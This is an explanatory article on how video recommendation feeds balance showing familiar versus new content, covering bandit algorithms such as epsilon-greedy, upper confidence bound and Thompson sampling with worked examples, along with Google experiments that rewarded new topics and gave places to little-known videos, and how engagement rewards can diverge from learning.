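# Exploration and exploitation in video recommendation feeds, and when algorithmic suggestions help learners

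## How a video feed chooses between familiar and new videos

A video feed is the stream of videos that an app such as TikTok or YouTube shows a viewer who has not searched for anything. A recommender system, software that picks items for each person from a large collection, decides what comes next. It can choose exploitation, showing more of what the viewer's past behaviour suggests they like, or exploration, showing something they may or may not like, partly to find out. Exploitation usually gets another video watched right away, while exploration often ends in a skip, and any benefit comes later.

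Researchers began studying the trade-off between familiar and new options in the 1930s, for medical trials, where a doctor must choose between the treatment that has done best so far and one with a shorter record. Some people claim that video feeds show users topics they could not have named in a search, and others claim that feeds narrow users' interests. Which claim is closer to the truth depends a good deal on how much a feed explores and how its designers measure the success of that exploration. The measure of success matters most to people who hope to learn from a feed.

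### Gathering, ranking and assembling

No app can evaluate every video in its collection for every viewer before the next one plays. Platforms therefore choose in stages, each passing a smaller set of videos to a more complex model. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that this balances accuracy against strict time limits. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), a mostly Google team, described the stages on a short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval programs first select candidates from billions of videos. A ranking model then scores and orders hundreds of them. The last stage arranges the final list to include varied material and serve the platform's business goals.

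Candidate gathering has to use little computation. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), one method is to use a simplified model that imitates the full ranking model as closely as it can, and the YouTube homepage used roughly this method at the time.

According to TikTok's published account of its feed, models estimate how likely a viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip a video, among other things, and combine the estimates into one score. The estimates also draw on other people's behaviour: if someone else engaged with two videos that a viewer also engaged with, the system may predict that a third video from that person's history will suit the viewer. The score is mostly a weighted sum. Suppose a platform gives a finished video a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. A video with a 60% chance of a finish and a 2% chance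 of a share scores 0.70, and ranks below one with chances of 50% and 6%, which scores 0.80. People choose the weights, and the right choice isn't obvious. He, Xu and Hu (2025), who built such a system for the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, acknowledge in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction, but they reported their success as a 1.39% rise in time spent in the app and a smaller rise in a seven-day measure of use.

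The top-ranked videos may still make a poor list. TikTok replaces some of them when neighbouring videos are too similar, such as when they use the same sound. Other systems evaluate whole sequences. *GReF* (2025) describes an approach in which one model proposes several orderings of the candidates and a second picks the best one.

Some engineers now want to replace the stages with a single model that generates recommendations directly, much as a language model generates text. Kuaishou ran such a model, OneRec, on 5% of its traffic for a week. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says time spent on the main app rose by only 0.01% when viewers were shown the model's own top choices, and by 0.54% when a second model chose from its output. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the better version still uses OneRec to gather candidates, 512 per request.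 They find that most models of this kind do the same, passing a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker.

### The feedback loop

The models in all these stages learn from viewers' responses, and viewers can respond only to what the system showed them. If a feed has shown a viewer 100 cooking videos, of which they watched 60, and one astronomy video, which they skipped, the next round of training has plenty of evidence about this person's interest in cooking and almost none about astronomy. The predicted response to astronomy stays low, so astronomy videos rank low, and the candidate-gathering stage may soon stop selecting them. The following round of training data then contains even more cooking, creating a feedback loop that reinforces the system's early guesses. Even if the viewer would have liked a second astronomy video, the data would not show it.

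Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) call this kind of feedback "self-censoring" in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They add that small, occasional signals may never be enough to change what the system recommends, so a wrong estimate can persist for as long as the system runs normally.

Training methods can make matters worse by treating a missing response as dislike. Chen and colleagues found this in generative recommenders, using five sets of Amazon product reviews. A common training step rewards the model when one of its guesses matches the item the person chose next, and penalises the other guesses in that batch, even though they were plausible too. After this training on one of the datasets, the model did better within its first ten results, but the share of people whose next item appeared among its top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. A video feed's log has the same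 gap as this shopping data, because it holds no response to a video the viewer never saw.

It is harder to say how much the loop narrows what people see. In the simulations of *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), repeated training on the system's own output made users behave more alike, especially those the recommendations served worst. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) reports simulated settings in which the loop reduced homogenisation instead. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that each simulated person's purchases became more diverse, while purchases overall became less diverse and more concentrated on a few popular items. Because the modeller decides how people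 respond in a simulation, these results show what the loop can do but not what it does to real viewers.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats a viewer's interests as a system that can drift to extremes. A perfectly accurate recommendation model often pushes them there quickly. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the best ways to slow this drift were random exploration that never stops and a pool of candidates that grows at a steady rate or faster.

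### Three purposes of exploration

Engineers explore for different reasons, and the reasons call for different videos.

The oldest reason for a feed to explore is to reduce the system's uncertainty about what a viewer likes. One skip is weak evidence of whether a person likes astronomy, and a few more showings would improve the estimate. On this view, the viewer gets a worse feed now so that the model can predict better later. In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue that this view is too narrow, because exploration can improve a viewer's experience fairly soon when people want some of it for its own sake.

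In user exploration, the system looks for interests a viewer hasn't yet shown. A very popular astronomy video may be the best test of an interest in astronomy, because the system already knows the video's general appeal well.

Item exploration gives new or little-watched videos, whose appeal is still unknown, a chance to find an audience. A cooking clip uploaded an hour ago is a good candidate for our cooking enthusiast, although it does nothing to widen that person's interests. The abstract of a 2022 conference talk, *Exploration in Recommender Systems*, makes nearly the same distinctions under different names. It describes a "rich gets richer" effect in which, without exploration, popular videos get more and more exposure.

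A single recommendation can serve all these purposes, as when a feed shows a brand-new astronomy video to a cooking enthusiast. But a platform that reports "more exploration" may have helped its uploaders a lot without widening the range of topics its viewers see.

### Regret, and four rules for choosing

The standard mathematical model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. In Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm chooses among K options over T rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a reward drawn from that option's fixed but unknown distribution. It gets no information about the options it did not pick. In a video feed, the options can be topics, and each round can be one video shown to the viewer. The reward is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if they skip.

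Regret measures how much an algorithm loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

R(T) = T × m − (m₁ + m₂ + … up to round T)

Here m is the average reward of the best option, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the average rewards of the options the algorithm chose in rounds 1, 2 and so on. If a viewer would watch 70% of astronomy videos and 60% of cooking videos, every cooking video shown adds 0.1 to the regret. If they would instead watch only 20% of astronomy videos and still 60% of cooking videos, every astronomy video shown adds 0.4. An algorithm does well in the long run if its regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

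The cooking and astronomy record, 60 watched out of 100 against 0 out of 1, separates the four best-known rules.

**Greedy choice** always takes the option with the best average so far. Cooking stands at 0.60 and astronomy at 0, so the rule picks cooking. It will always pick cooking, because an average that includes 60 watched videos can never fall to zero, however many cooking videos the viewer later skips. If the true rate for astronomy is 70%, the feed loses about 100 watched videos in every thousand showings. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this as the reason greedy regret generally grows in proportion to time: the best option can do badly on its first try and never get another. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) ran ten thousand simulations with three options that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. In some runs, the greedy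 rule settled on an inferior option and stayed there.

**Epsilon-greedy** makes the greedy choice most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random. *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) gives the chance of each non-leading option as ε/K, where K is the number of options. With ε at 10% and two topics, the next video is astronomy 5% of the time, so the feed keeps trying astronomy. But the 5% does not respond to evidence. If the viewer really watches only 20% of astronomy videos, the feed still shows about 50 of them per thousand, even after the evidence is clear, and the viewer watches about 20 fewer videos than if the feed always showed the leading topic. In theory, lowering ε over time slows the growth of regret, and Slivkins states a bound that grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

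**The upper confidence bound** rule, in its basic form UCB1, adds to each option's average a bonus for having been tried seldom, and picks the highest total. Slivkins describes the idea as optimism under uncertainty: treat each option as though it were as good as the data so far allow. The score is

mean + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of showings so far, n is the number for that option and ln is the natural logarithm. With t = 101, cooking scores 0.60 + √(2 × 4.615 / 100), or about 0.90. Astronomy scores 0 + √(2 × 4.615 / 1), or about 3.04. So astronomy comes next. A score of 3.04 is obviously not a probability of watching; it records that one trial is nearly no information. The rule is also persistent. Each further showing shrinks the bonus, but if the viewer skips every time, the feed shows eleven more astronomy videos in a row before cooking regains the lead. In exchange, regret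 grows only with the logarithm of T, which is the slowest growth possible, up to a constant factor.

**Thompson sampling** draws a random plausible payoff for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Each draw comes from a probability distribution over the option's true watch rate. The method starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After s watched and f skipped videos, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the rule in this form. Cooking has Beta(61, 41), a narrow hump around 0.6. Astronomy has Beta(1, 2), which slopes down from 0 to 1 and has an average of one third.

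Astronomy's draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds a given number c with probability (1 − c)². Averaging that over cooking's distribution gives astronomy's chance of winning the draw, which is (41 × 42) / (102 × 103), or about 16%. Russo and colleagues note that this is also the probability, given the data, that astronomy is the better option. The feed therefore tries each topic with a probability about equal to its chance of being best.

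The rules differ again once the viewer has seen a second astronomy video. The table gives the chance that the next video is astronomy.

| Rule | Now | After a second skip | If the viewer watches the second one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 10%) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 16% | 7% | 36% |

Of the methods compared here, only Thompson sampling adjusts the probability of choosing each option at every step. Its advantage grows with the number of options. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two options have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally, so it gives as many to the second option, which is almost certainly not the best, as to the third, which has barely been tested. Thompson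 sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%.

This does not mean that every feed should use it. Kuleshov and Precup compared six algorithms and found that simple heuristics, including epsilon-greedy, beat the theoretically stronger upper-confidence rules in most settings, often by a wide margin. They did not test Thompson sampling, and a finite trial does not show the regret that builds up slowly and counts against a rule in theory. Still, their results are a reason to be wary of choosing a rule for its theoretical guarantees. Su and colleagues raise a related doubt about feeds, where responses are noisy and arrive late. UCB1 also begins by trying every option once, which is impossible with billions of videos. Nor is a viewer's rate for astronomy fixed, because videos vary in quality and tastes change. Working systems therefore have to generalise across similar videos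 and viewers. Su and colleagues did this by adding Thompson sampling to a neural ranking model, a method known as the neural linear bandit.

### Diversity, novelty and serendipity

Regret accounts only for rewards, so researchers use other measures to describe how exploration changes what a feed contains. The names of these measures have overlapping everyday meanings.

Diversity is how many different topics or sources a feed or a viewing history covers. A feed that mixes cooking, gardening and football is diverse even if the viewer has followed all of them for years. Novelty is how unfamiliar or little-watched the recommended items are. A cooking clip with a dozen views is novel, but adding it to a cooking feed doesn't make the feed more diverse. A recommendation is serendipitous if it is unlike the viewer's history and the viewer enjoys it. The astronomy video that our viewer skipped was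 novel, and it would also have been serendipitous if they had enjoyed it.

A system can easily make recommendations more diverse and novel, even if users don't like the results. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested an exploration method by measuring how similar the items in a list were to one another and how unexpected they were given a user's history. For lists of ten items and the longer histories, exploration cut the similarity score from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73, but conventional methods that explored less had substantially higher relevance. Serendipity is harder to produce. Xu and colleagues examined accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity separately in a live Google system, and identified serendipity as the quality that changes users' behaviour and improves their long-term experience.

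### Watching more and learning more

In the bandit model, the designer chooses the reward. Slivkins lists uses in which the reward is a patient's health outcome, the number of clicks, or whether a person follows a recommendation. The algorithm then finds whatever produces the most of that reward.

Feeds usually use engagement as the reward, meaning measured use such as watch time, likes, completed videos and return visits. Su and colleagues used video completion. TikTok's list of predicted responses, which the company describes as non-exhaustive, includes finishing a video, skipping it, time spent viewing and tapping the soundtrack, but does not include whether the viewer understood or remembered anything.

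Engagement can go along with learning, since a person who leaves after three seconds learns nothing, but the more engaging video may also teach less. For example, 80% of viewers might finish one video on why the Moon has phases, but only 20% could answer a question about it the next day. Another video on the same topic might have 50% of viewers finish and 40% able to answer. Any of the exploring rules above would tend towards the first video if the reward were completion, and towards the second if it were a correct answer the next day. More exploration would not help a feed that rewards completion, because it would only make the feed better at finding videos that people finish.

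Mastery, which is how well a learner shows the taught skill in a test or quiz, is also harder to measure than a skip. A feed can record a skip within seconds with no extra effort from the viewer, but a quiz interrupts the feed, and a test of what someone remembers has to wait a day or a week. Learning apps already ask their users questions, which is why some designers there have built bandit algorithms that reward learning directly. The maker of an entertainment feed would have to add such questions first.

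## Google's experiment in rewarding new interests

A designer can push a feed towards unfamiliar topics while still rewarding engagement, by making engagement count for more when the topic is new to the viewer. A Google team tried this on live users, and *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment in full. The summary by Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier covers the same work.

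Neither text names the platform. Chen and colleagues describe it only as commercial and serving billions of users, and they refer to items rather than videos. YouTube is a reasonable guess because the system they modified came from an earlier Google project there, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

### The system they started from

The baseline used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward over time. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the YouTube version. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time, condenses the viewer's history into a list of numbers. The system uses these numbers to compute a probability for each item in the collection. It recommends the most probable items and fills the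 remaining places by drawing items at random according to their probabilities.

In the YouTube version, the reward for a recommendation was based on the viewer's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, with later activity counting for less. A video the viewer did not click received no reward. If someone watched a three-minute clip and then 20 more minutes of videos, the clip's reward would include its own three minutes and a discounted share of the 20.

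This system already explored a little. The YouTube team ruled out epsilon-greedy because random picks would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Sampling from the model's own probabilities did not measurably change watch time. When the team also trained a model on the responses of the 5% of users who received sampled recommendations, watch time rose by 0.07%. Collecting better data is the oldest use of exploration, and the 2021 experiment tested whether exploration could also benefit viewers directly.

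By then the system was choosing from the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours. The changes described below affected only this source of candidates, and a separate ranking model could still rank any of its choices lower.

### Three changes

The first change, entropy regularisation, rewards the system for spreading its choices more evenly. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each item's probability and the sum runs over all items. With four items, entropy is about 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. It is about 1.39, the maximum, if each has 25%. Training maximises the usual reward plus α times the entropy, so a larger α flattens the probabilities more. The entropy term doesn't depend on whether the viewer would like the items whose probabilities it raises.

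The second change multiplied a recommendation's reward by a constant, 4 in the live test, when the viewer engaged with an item on a new topic. A topic counted as new if the viewer had not engaged with anything on it in the past 7 days. The team defined the topics by grouping items into 10,000 clusters, based on which ones people consumed one after another. With so many clusters, bread baking and cake decorating might well count as separate topics.

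The 7-day rule also rewarded the return of lapsed interests. Chen and colleagues report that 36% of the training examples received the boost when "new" meant absent from the viewer's history for a day, 19% when it meant absent for a week and 12% when it meant absent for a year. So more than a third of the examples that counted as discoveries under the 7-day rule involved a topic the viewer had already engaged with during the past year.

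The third change marked which past events in the viewer's history had been discoveries of this kind. The team wanted the network to adjust its picture of the viewer more after a discovery than after a routine view. They measured this with the network's input gate, which controls how strongly each event updates that picture. The marker barely changed the average gate value for discoveries (0.1765, against 0.1741 with the boost alone) but lowered it for all other events from 0.1586 to 0.1409, so the network mostly learned to give routine views less weight.

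### Why the reward is multiplied

Reinforcement-learning researchers had usually encouraged exploration by adding a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and the upper confidence bound rule works in a similar way. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reward instead. The table shows the difference with invented numbers, using minutes of viewing as the reward.

| Recommendation | Reward earned | Add 10 if the topic is new | Multiply by 4 if the topic is new |
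|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video, familiar topic, watched | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Pottery video, new topic, watched | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Astronomy video, new topic, skipped | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the bonus is added to the reward, the skipped astronomy video scores nearly as high as the cooking video that the viewer watched. A system trained on these scores would learn to show unfamiliar videos whether or not viewers wanted them. Multiplying the reward by the bonus instead keeps a skipped video's score at zero.

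Multiplying also widens the gap in reward between good discoveries and weak ones. If the viewer watched another new topic for three minutes, it would earn 13 under the added bonus, 2 less than pottery. Under the multiplier it would earn 12, which is 8 less.

In this simplified picture, the factor of 4 means that a new topic beats a familiar one whenever its expected reward is more than a quarter as large. The designers therefore accept some loss of viewing now, and the experiment tested whether later gains make up for it.

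The method can multiply only rewards that viewers have given, so the first showing of a topic has to come from the baseline's random sampling or another source of candidates.

Chen and colleagues also define a discovery relative to the system, as an interest "previously unknown (to the recommender)". Someone who has owned a telescope for twenty years but has never watched an astronomy video on the platform would count as discovering astronomy with their first one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feeds show people topics they could not have named in a search.

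### Results

The team first compared the versions offline, using close to a billion user histories and holding back 1% of them for evaluation. Accuracy measures how well the system's top 50 items matched what the viewer went on to consume. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that belong to different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that viewers engaged with on topics absent from their history for the past year. The last column shows the results of live A/B tests, which randomly assigned users to different versions.

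| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity | Enjoyment measure in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (comparison) |
| Entropy, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | No significant gain |
| Boost for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |
| Boost plus marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 | Further gain over the boost alone |
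| Boost for new creators | 0.059 | 0.807 | 0.039 | No effect |

Entropy regularisation raised both diversity and novelty, as intended, but users did not measurably enjoy the platform more. At the stronger setting, the live results were slightly worse than the baseline. The boost for new topics reached the same diversity and did better on serendipity. With the boost and the marker together, 46 items in every thousand were serendipitous, compared with 37 for the baseline and 38 for the marker alone.

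Chen and colleagues present their conclusion about serendipity and long-term experience as a hypothesis, and the table moderately supports it. The stronger entropy setting matched the boost on diversity but was less accurate, which could explain why it failed. The weaker setting matched the boost on accuracy and still produced no gain, which suggests that serendipity made the difference, although this setting was also less diverse than the boost. Stronger support is hard to get from so few versions.

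The version that boosted new creators also achieved its immediate aim, raising serendipity measured by creator from 0.078 to 0.087, but the live result was neutral. Cooking enthusiasts apparently benefit less from a second cooking channel than from a second subject.

During the six-week live test, users who got the boost returned to the platform on more days than the control group. They also engaged with more topics each week, and that gap grew over time. Here the feedback loop seems to have widened people's viewing instead of narrowing it. The topic count is weaker evidence than the return visits, because the boost directly rewarded engagement with topics missing from the previous week.

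The result for casual users comes from a different test. Chen and colleagues sorted users into four levels by how many of the past 14 days they had been active, and casual users were active on one to four of those days. Significantly more casual users became core users when the system had both the boost and the marker than when it had only the boost. The test lasted two weeks, which is short for a claim about long-term experience.

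The experiment is now five years old, and its gains were measured against a 2021 system. A more recent test, reported in *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different method on the short-video feed of Taobao, the Chinese shopping app. When the researchers added randomly chosen videos from categories that a viewer had not seen in the past 15 days, the number of newly encountered categories rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was significant. When they instead used videos that the ranking model had scored highly for that viewer during the past 30 days but that the feed had never shown, newly encountered categories rose by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%.

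Their explanation is that ranking models overestimate interest in unfamiliar material. Predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by about 4% in familiar categories, 15% in unfamiliar ones, and 24% when the system artificially raised the scores of unfamiliar videos. Exploration worked for both companies only when they had some evidence that the viewer would like the unfamiliar item. Google used viewers' actual responses as evidence, and Taobao used its model's confident predictions.

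### How much exploration viewers tolerate

Neither experiment shows how much exploration viewers will accept before they object. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) tested this directly with more than 600 people in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*. According to *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, a Microsoft article about the study, participants looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service and could save candidates to a shortlist. A panel of five recommendations changed to match the shortlist. The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all five of these with random films to see the worst effect exploration could have.

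When the panel included one or two random films, people reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency, and they used the recommendations about as much as before. When it included many, ratings and use both dropped sharply. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, says the harm in Schnabel's study began when random films made up more than 60% of the list, or at least four films in a panel of five.

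This result doesn't justify making 40% of a video feed random. Someone looking at five films can ignore two of them at a glance, but a feed that plays one video at a time makes the viewer watch the start of each bad guess. The study also covered one choice of film, not weeks of use. One outside experiment suggests that variety can reduce watch time for short videos. *WatchLens* (2026) compared two ways of choosing what to offer after each video, from a pool of 1,000 popular videos in five categories. People watched longer when the list came from the same category as the current video than when it was spread evenly over all five.

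Tolerance for exploratory recommendations also depends on how they are presented. Kim had 94 people choose films with two interfaces, one that mixed exploratory items into the ordinary recommendations and one that put them in a separate, labelled list. People gave more feedback on the exploratory items in the labelled list and rated that interface higher for trust and satisfaction.

In *i like to explore sometimes*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2015) found large differences in the appetite for novelty, both between people and in the same person over time. For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 users of the film site MovieLens. Twelve of the 16 who answered said the site had at some point narrowed its suggestions too much to what they had already seen, but six of the ten who gave an opinion on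 this were neutral. Narrow suggestions can be useful to someone who just wants a film to watch that evening.

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (April 2026), Ayiku, Emebo and Osei try to find the point for each user beyond which more exploration brings no further benefit, which they call exploration saturation. They ran four standard recommendation models on public records of film ratings and music listening. They grouped the models' lists by how widely each spread over different kinds of item, then checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next. On the music data, one model did steadily worse as its lists became broader, while another improved at first and then levelled off. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier than users with long ones.

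The idea is sensible, but the method can't show much about tolerance, because none of these users ever saw the recommendations. If a list covers more kinds of music, it has less room for the kind the user was about to play, so it will often score worse even if the user would have welcomed the variety. *NEXT* (2026), which tested a recommender on a live short-video platform, argues more generally that offline accuracy scores reward a system for repeating past behaviour and penalise new suggestions.

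The finding about short histories has another problem. Ayiku and colleagues place a user's saturation point at the first increase in exploration that brings no improvement. When a user has few records, the averages are noisy, so an early increase will often show no improvement by chance alone.

The Taobao test offers better evidence that newer or less active users need different treatment. The share of unfamiliar categories in the feed rose by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users and hardly changed for the least active. Fan and colleagues attribute this to supply rather than a dislike of novelty, since the model has few chances to score videos for people who seldom open the app. Casual users became more active in Google's experiment, which is a reason not to assume that they want less exploration.

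### Outcomes that the platform defines

Every live outcome in the Google experiment is the platform's own measure. Chen and colleagues say their main one captures users' overall enjoyment, but not what goes into it. The earlier YouTube paper uses the word loosely. In one of its tests, watch time did not change significantly while the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, and the team concluded that users were "getting more enjoyment". But people who open more videos in the same amount of time spend less time on each, which could mean they are skipping more. In the next test, watch time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, and the team counted that as an improvement too.

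Return visits are harder to dismiss as evidence that people like a feed, since those who dislike it can stay away. But people also return out of habit, and the platform earns money from them either way. A count of active days therefore doesn't show whether becoming a core user improves a casual user's life.

Serendipity raises a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues count an item as serendipitous if the viewer engages with it and its topic is new to them. *SPADE* (2026) points out that measures which ignore popularity often reward mainstream items just for being new to the user. That may apply here, since the boost left the novelty scores almost unchanged and so seems to have widened people's topics mainly through items that were already popular. Su and colleagues studied item exploration in a later Google experiment.

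Binst and Smets (2026) report in *The Serendiptionnaire* that there was previously no validated questionnaire for serendipity as people experience it, and that many studies used a novelty scale instead. They developed a questionnaire through 27 interviews with people who were browsing apps such as TikTok, YouTube and Spotify. They define a serendipitous item as one that is unplanned, fresh and enriching. For example, it might spark curiosity or help with a problem. A viewer could finish a video on a new topic, and so earn the system its fourfold reward, without finding the video enriching.

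Chen and colleagues report no survey of their users, so it is unknown whether people valued the new topics as much as their return visits suggest. Surveys are practical even on a large platform. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained partly on viewers' answers to satisfaction questions. In a seven-day live test, both watch time and reported satisfaction rose.

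## Google's experiment in showing little-known videos

Google's 2021 experiment boosted new topics, which widened people's viewing mainly through videos that were already popular. How item exploration benefits viewers is less obvious, since an untested cooking clip will usually please them less than a reliable one. Su and colleagues argue that viewers benefit later, because exploration increases the number of videos that the system can recommend with confidence. They ran one experiment to test whether exploration helps more videos succeed, and another to test whether people who can reach more videos are more satisfied. The paper does not name the short-video platform, though YouTube Shorts is a reasonable guess for a Google team.

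### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups of users draw on the same collection of videos. Suppose that only group A's feed gives new videos extra showings, and a new astronomy clip gets its first hundred likes there. The ranking model learns from everybody's responses, so it starts recommending the clip to group B too. Because the clip succeeds in both groups, its success doesn't show up as a difference between them. But only group A's viewers had to skip the new clips that failed. Su and colleagues say that regular tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement.

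Small test groups make the problem worse. On a platform with a million new videos, exploration might add 100 million showings a day if every user took part, or 100 per video. A test on 5% of users would add only 5 million, or five per video, which is too few to change much.

Su and colleagues therefore split both the users and the videos. A random 5% of users see only videos from a random 5% of the collection, and a comparison group of the same size sees only videos from a different 5%. In the example, the 5 million showings now go to 50,000 videos, so each gets the 100 showings it would get if the whole platform explored. They often put all of one creator's videos in the same group, so that one video's success could not affect the creator's videos in the other group.

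This design is better for studying videos than for studying viewers, because each viewer's feed draws on only a twentieth of the usual collection. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, rejected it for Pinterest, a site where people find and save images, partly because it cannot measure how users respond to the full collection. They also say that the smaller collection reduces engagement, which limits how many tests can run at once, and that splitting every collection on the site would cost too much.

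### Reserving places for unproven videos

In Su's first experiment, the control group kept the existing recommender system, which had no explicit exploration. The treatment group had the same system but with some places in the feed reserved for videos that were recent or had few positive interactions. A separate program proposed candidates for these places by comparing videos with what the viewer had watched, and the usual ranking model ordered them.

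*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google fills a place in the feed reserved for new or little-watched videos. A model picks 50 of them using features such as topic and language, and a filter drops those that have already found enough viewers. Thompson sampling narrows the rest to ten, using each video's record of clicks that led to at least ten seconds of viewing. The main ranking model then picks one.

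A simple count of successful videos would favour the treatment group, because its videos get extra views from the reserved places. Su and colleagues therefore set a threshold of positive interactions at which a video "graduates". A graduated video can no longer appear in a reserved place, and only its later positive interactions count. The table shows how many more videos passed each mark in the treatment group than in the control group.

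| Positive interactions after graduation | Time allowed | Increase in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The gain stayed near 50% at the higher marks, though it should have faded if the reserved places had only given weak videos a brief push. The old system had apparently been missing future hits about as often as modest successes. The figure for 10 million probably rests on few videos, since each group had only 5% of the collection. Su and colleagues give no margins of error for these percentages.

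The gap between the groups kept widening, which the team attributes to creators in the treatment group making more videos that succeeded. Wang and colleagues also saw uploads rise during a month-long test. But both of Su's groups had the same number of viewers, so new videos probably gained much of their attention at the expense of other videos.

Su and colleagues do not report what viewers lost because of the reserved places. In Wang's test, which also split users and videos together, total time on the platform fell 0.12%, while time spent on videos from creators with few subscribers rose 5.5%. The number of videos with more than 1,000 showings a day rose 7.2%. This increase is far below Su's figures, partly because Wang's measure counts showings, which popular videos get with or without a reserved place.

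A later Google system wastes fewer showings by choosing the audience for each new video. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, estimate a video's satisfaction rate from viewers' responses and withhold the video from anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that rate. With a uniform prior, a video that satisfied 60 of its first 100 viewers has an estimated rate of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the cut-off is about 0.50. A video that satisfied 6 of 10 has a lower cut-off, about 0.31, because fewer responses make the estimate less certain. A viewer with a predicted satisfaction of 0.45 could see the second video but not the first. On a large short-video service, this rule cut exploratory showings by 20%, and the number of videos the system could recommend still grew by 10%.

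### Removing videos to find out what they are worth

To test how the size of the collection affects viewers' satisfaction, Su and colleagues spent four weeks hiding a random share of all videos from a group that made up 5% of traffic. Each viewer had a different, fixed set of videos hidden, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system gathered extra candidates to make up for the missing ones. To hide 20% of the collection, for example, a program that normally gathers 100 candidates would gather 125, and the system would discard about 25.

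The team then counted satisfied daily users, people who had satisfactory interactions that day according to a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys. Their number fell at every level of removal. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of successful videos. Su and colleagues infer that adding videos would make more people satisfied, but they warn that the straight-line relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

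A more serious weakness is that random removal takes away favourites along with obscure videos. When 20% of the collection is removed, a cooking enthusiast loses about a fifth of the best cooking clips. Exploration adds videos the system had passed over, and only some of them turn out to be good, so the harm from removing videos probably overstates the benefit of adding the same number. The team considered removing only exploratory videos, which would have matched the question better, but decided the result might depend on which exploration system they used.

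*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports a test closer to that alternative on a large Asian short-video platform. In December 2022, the platform hid half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million viewers and left the feeds of another 9.1 million unchanged. Small creators are those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of creators there. Over 11 days, the viewers who lost these videos spent 0.33% more time watching than the others. One likely reason is that small creators' videos were of lower quality, since only 15.7% of their views reached or nearly reached the end, compared with 36.0% for other creators.

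This result doesn't contradict Su's, because the test was shorter and measured watch time instead of satisfaction. But it shows that what a platform removes matters as much as the amount.

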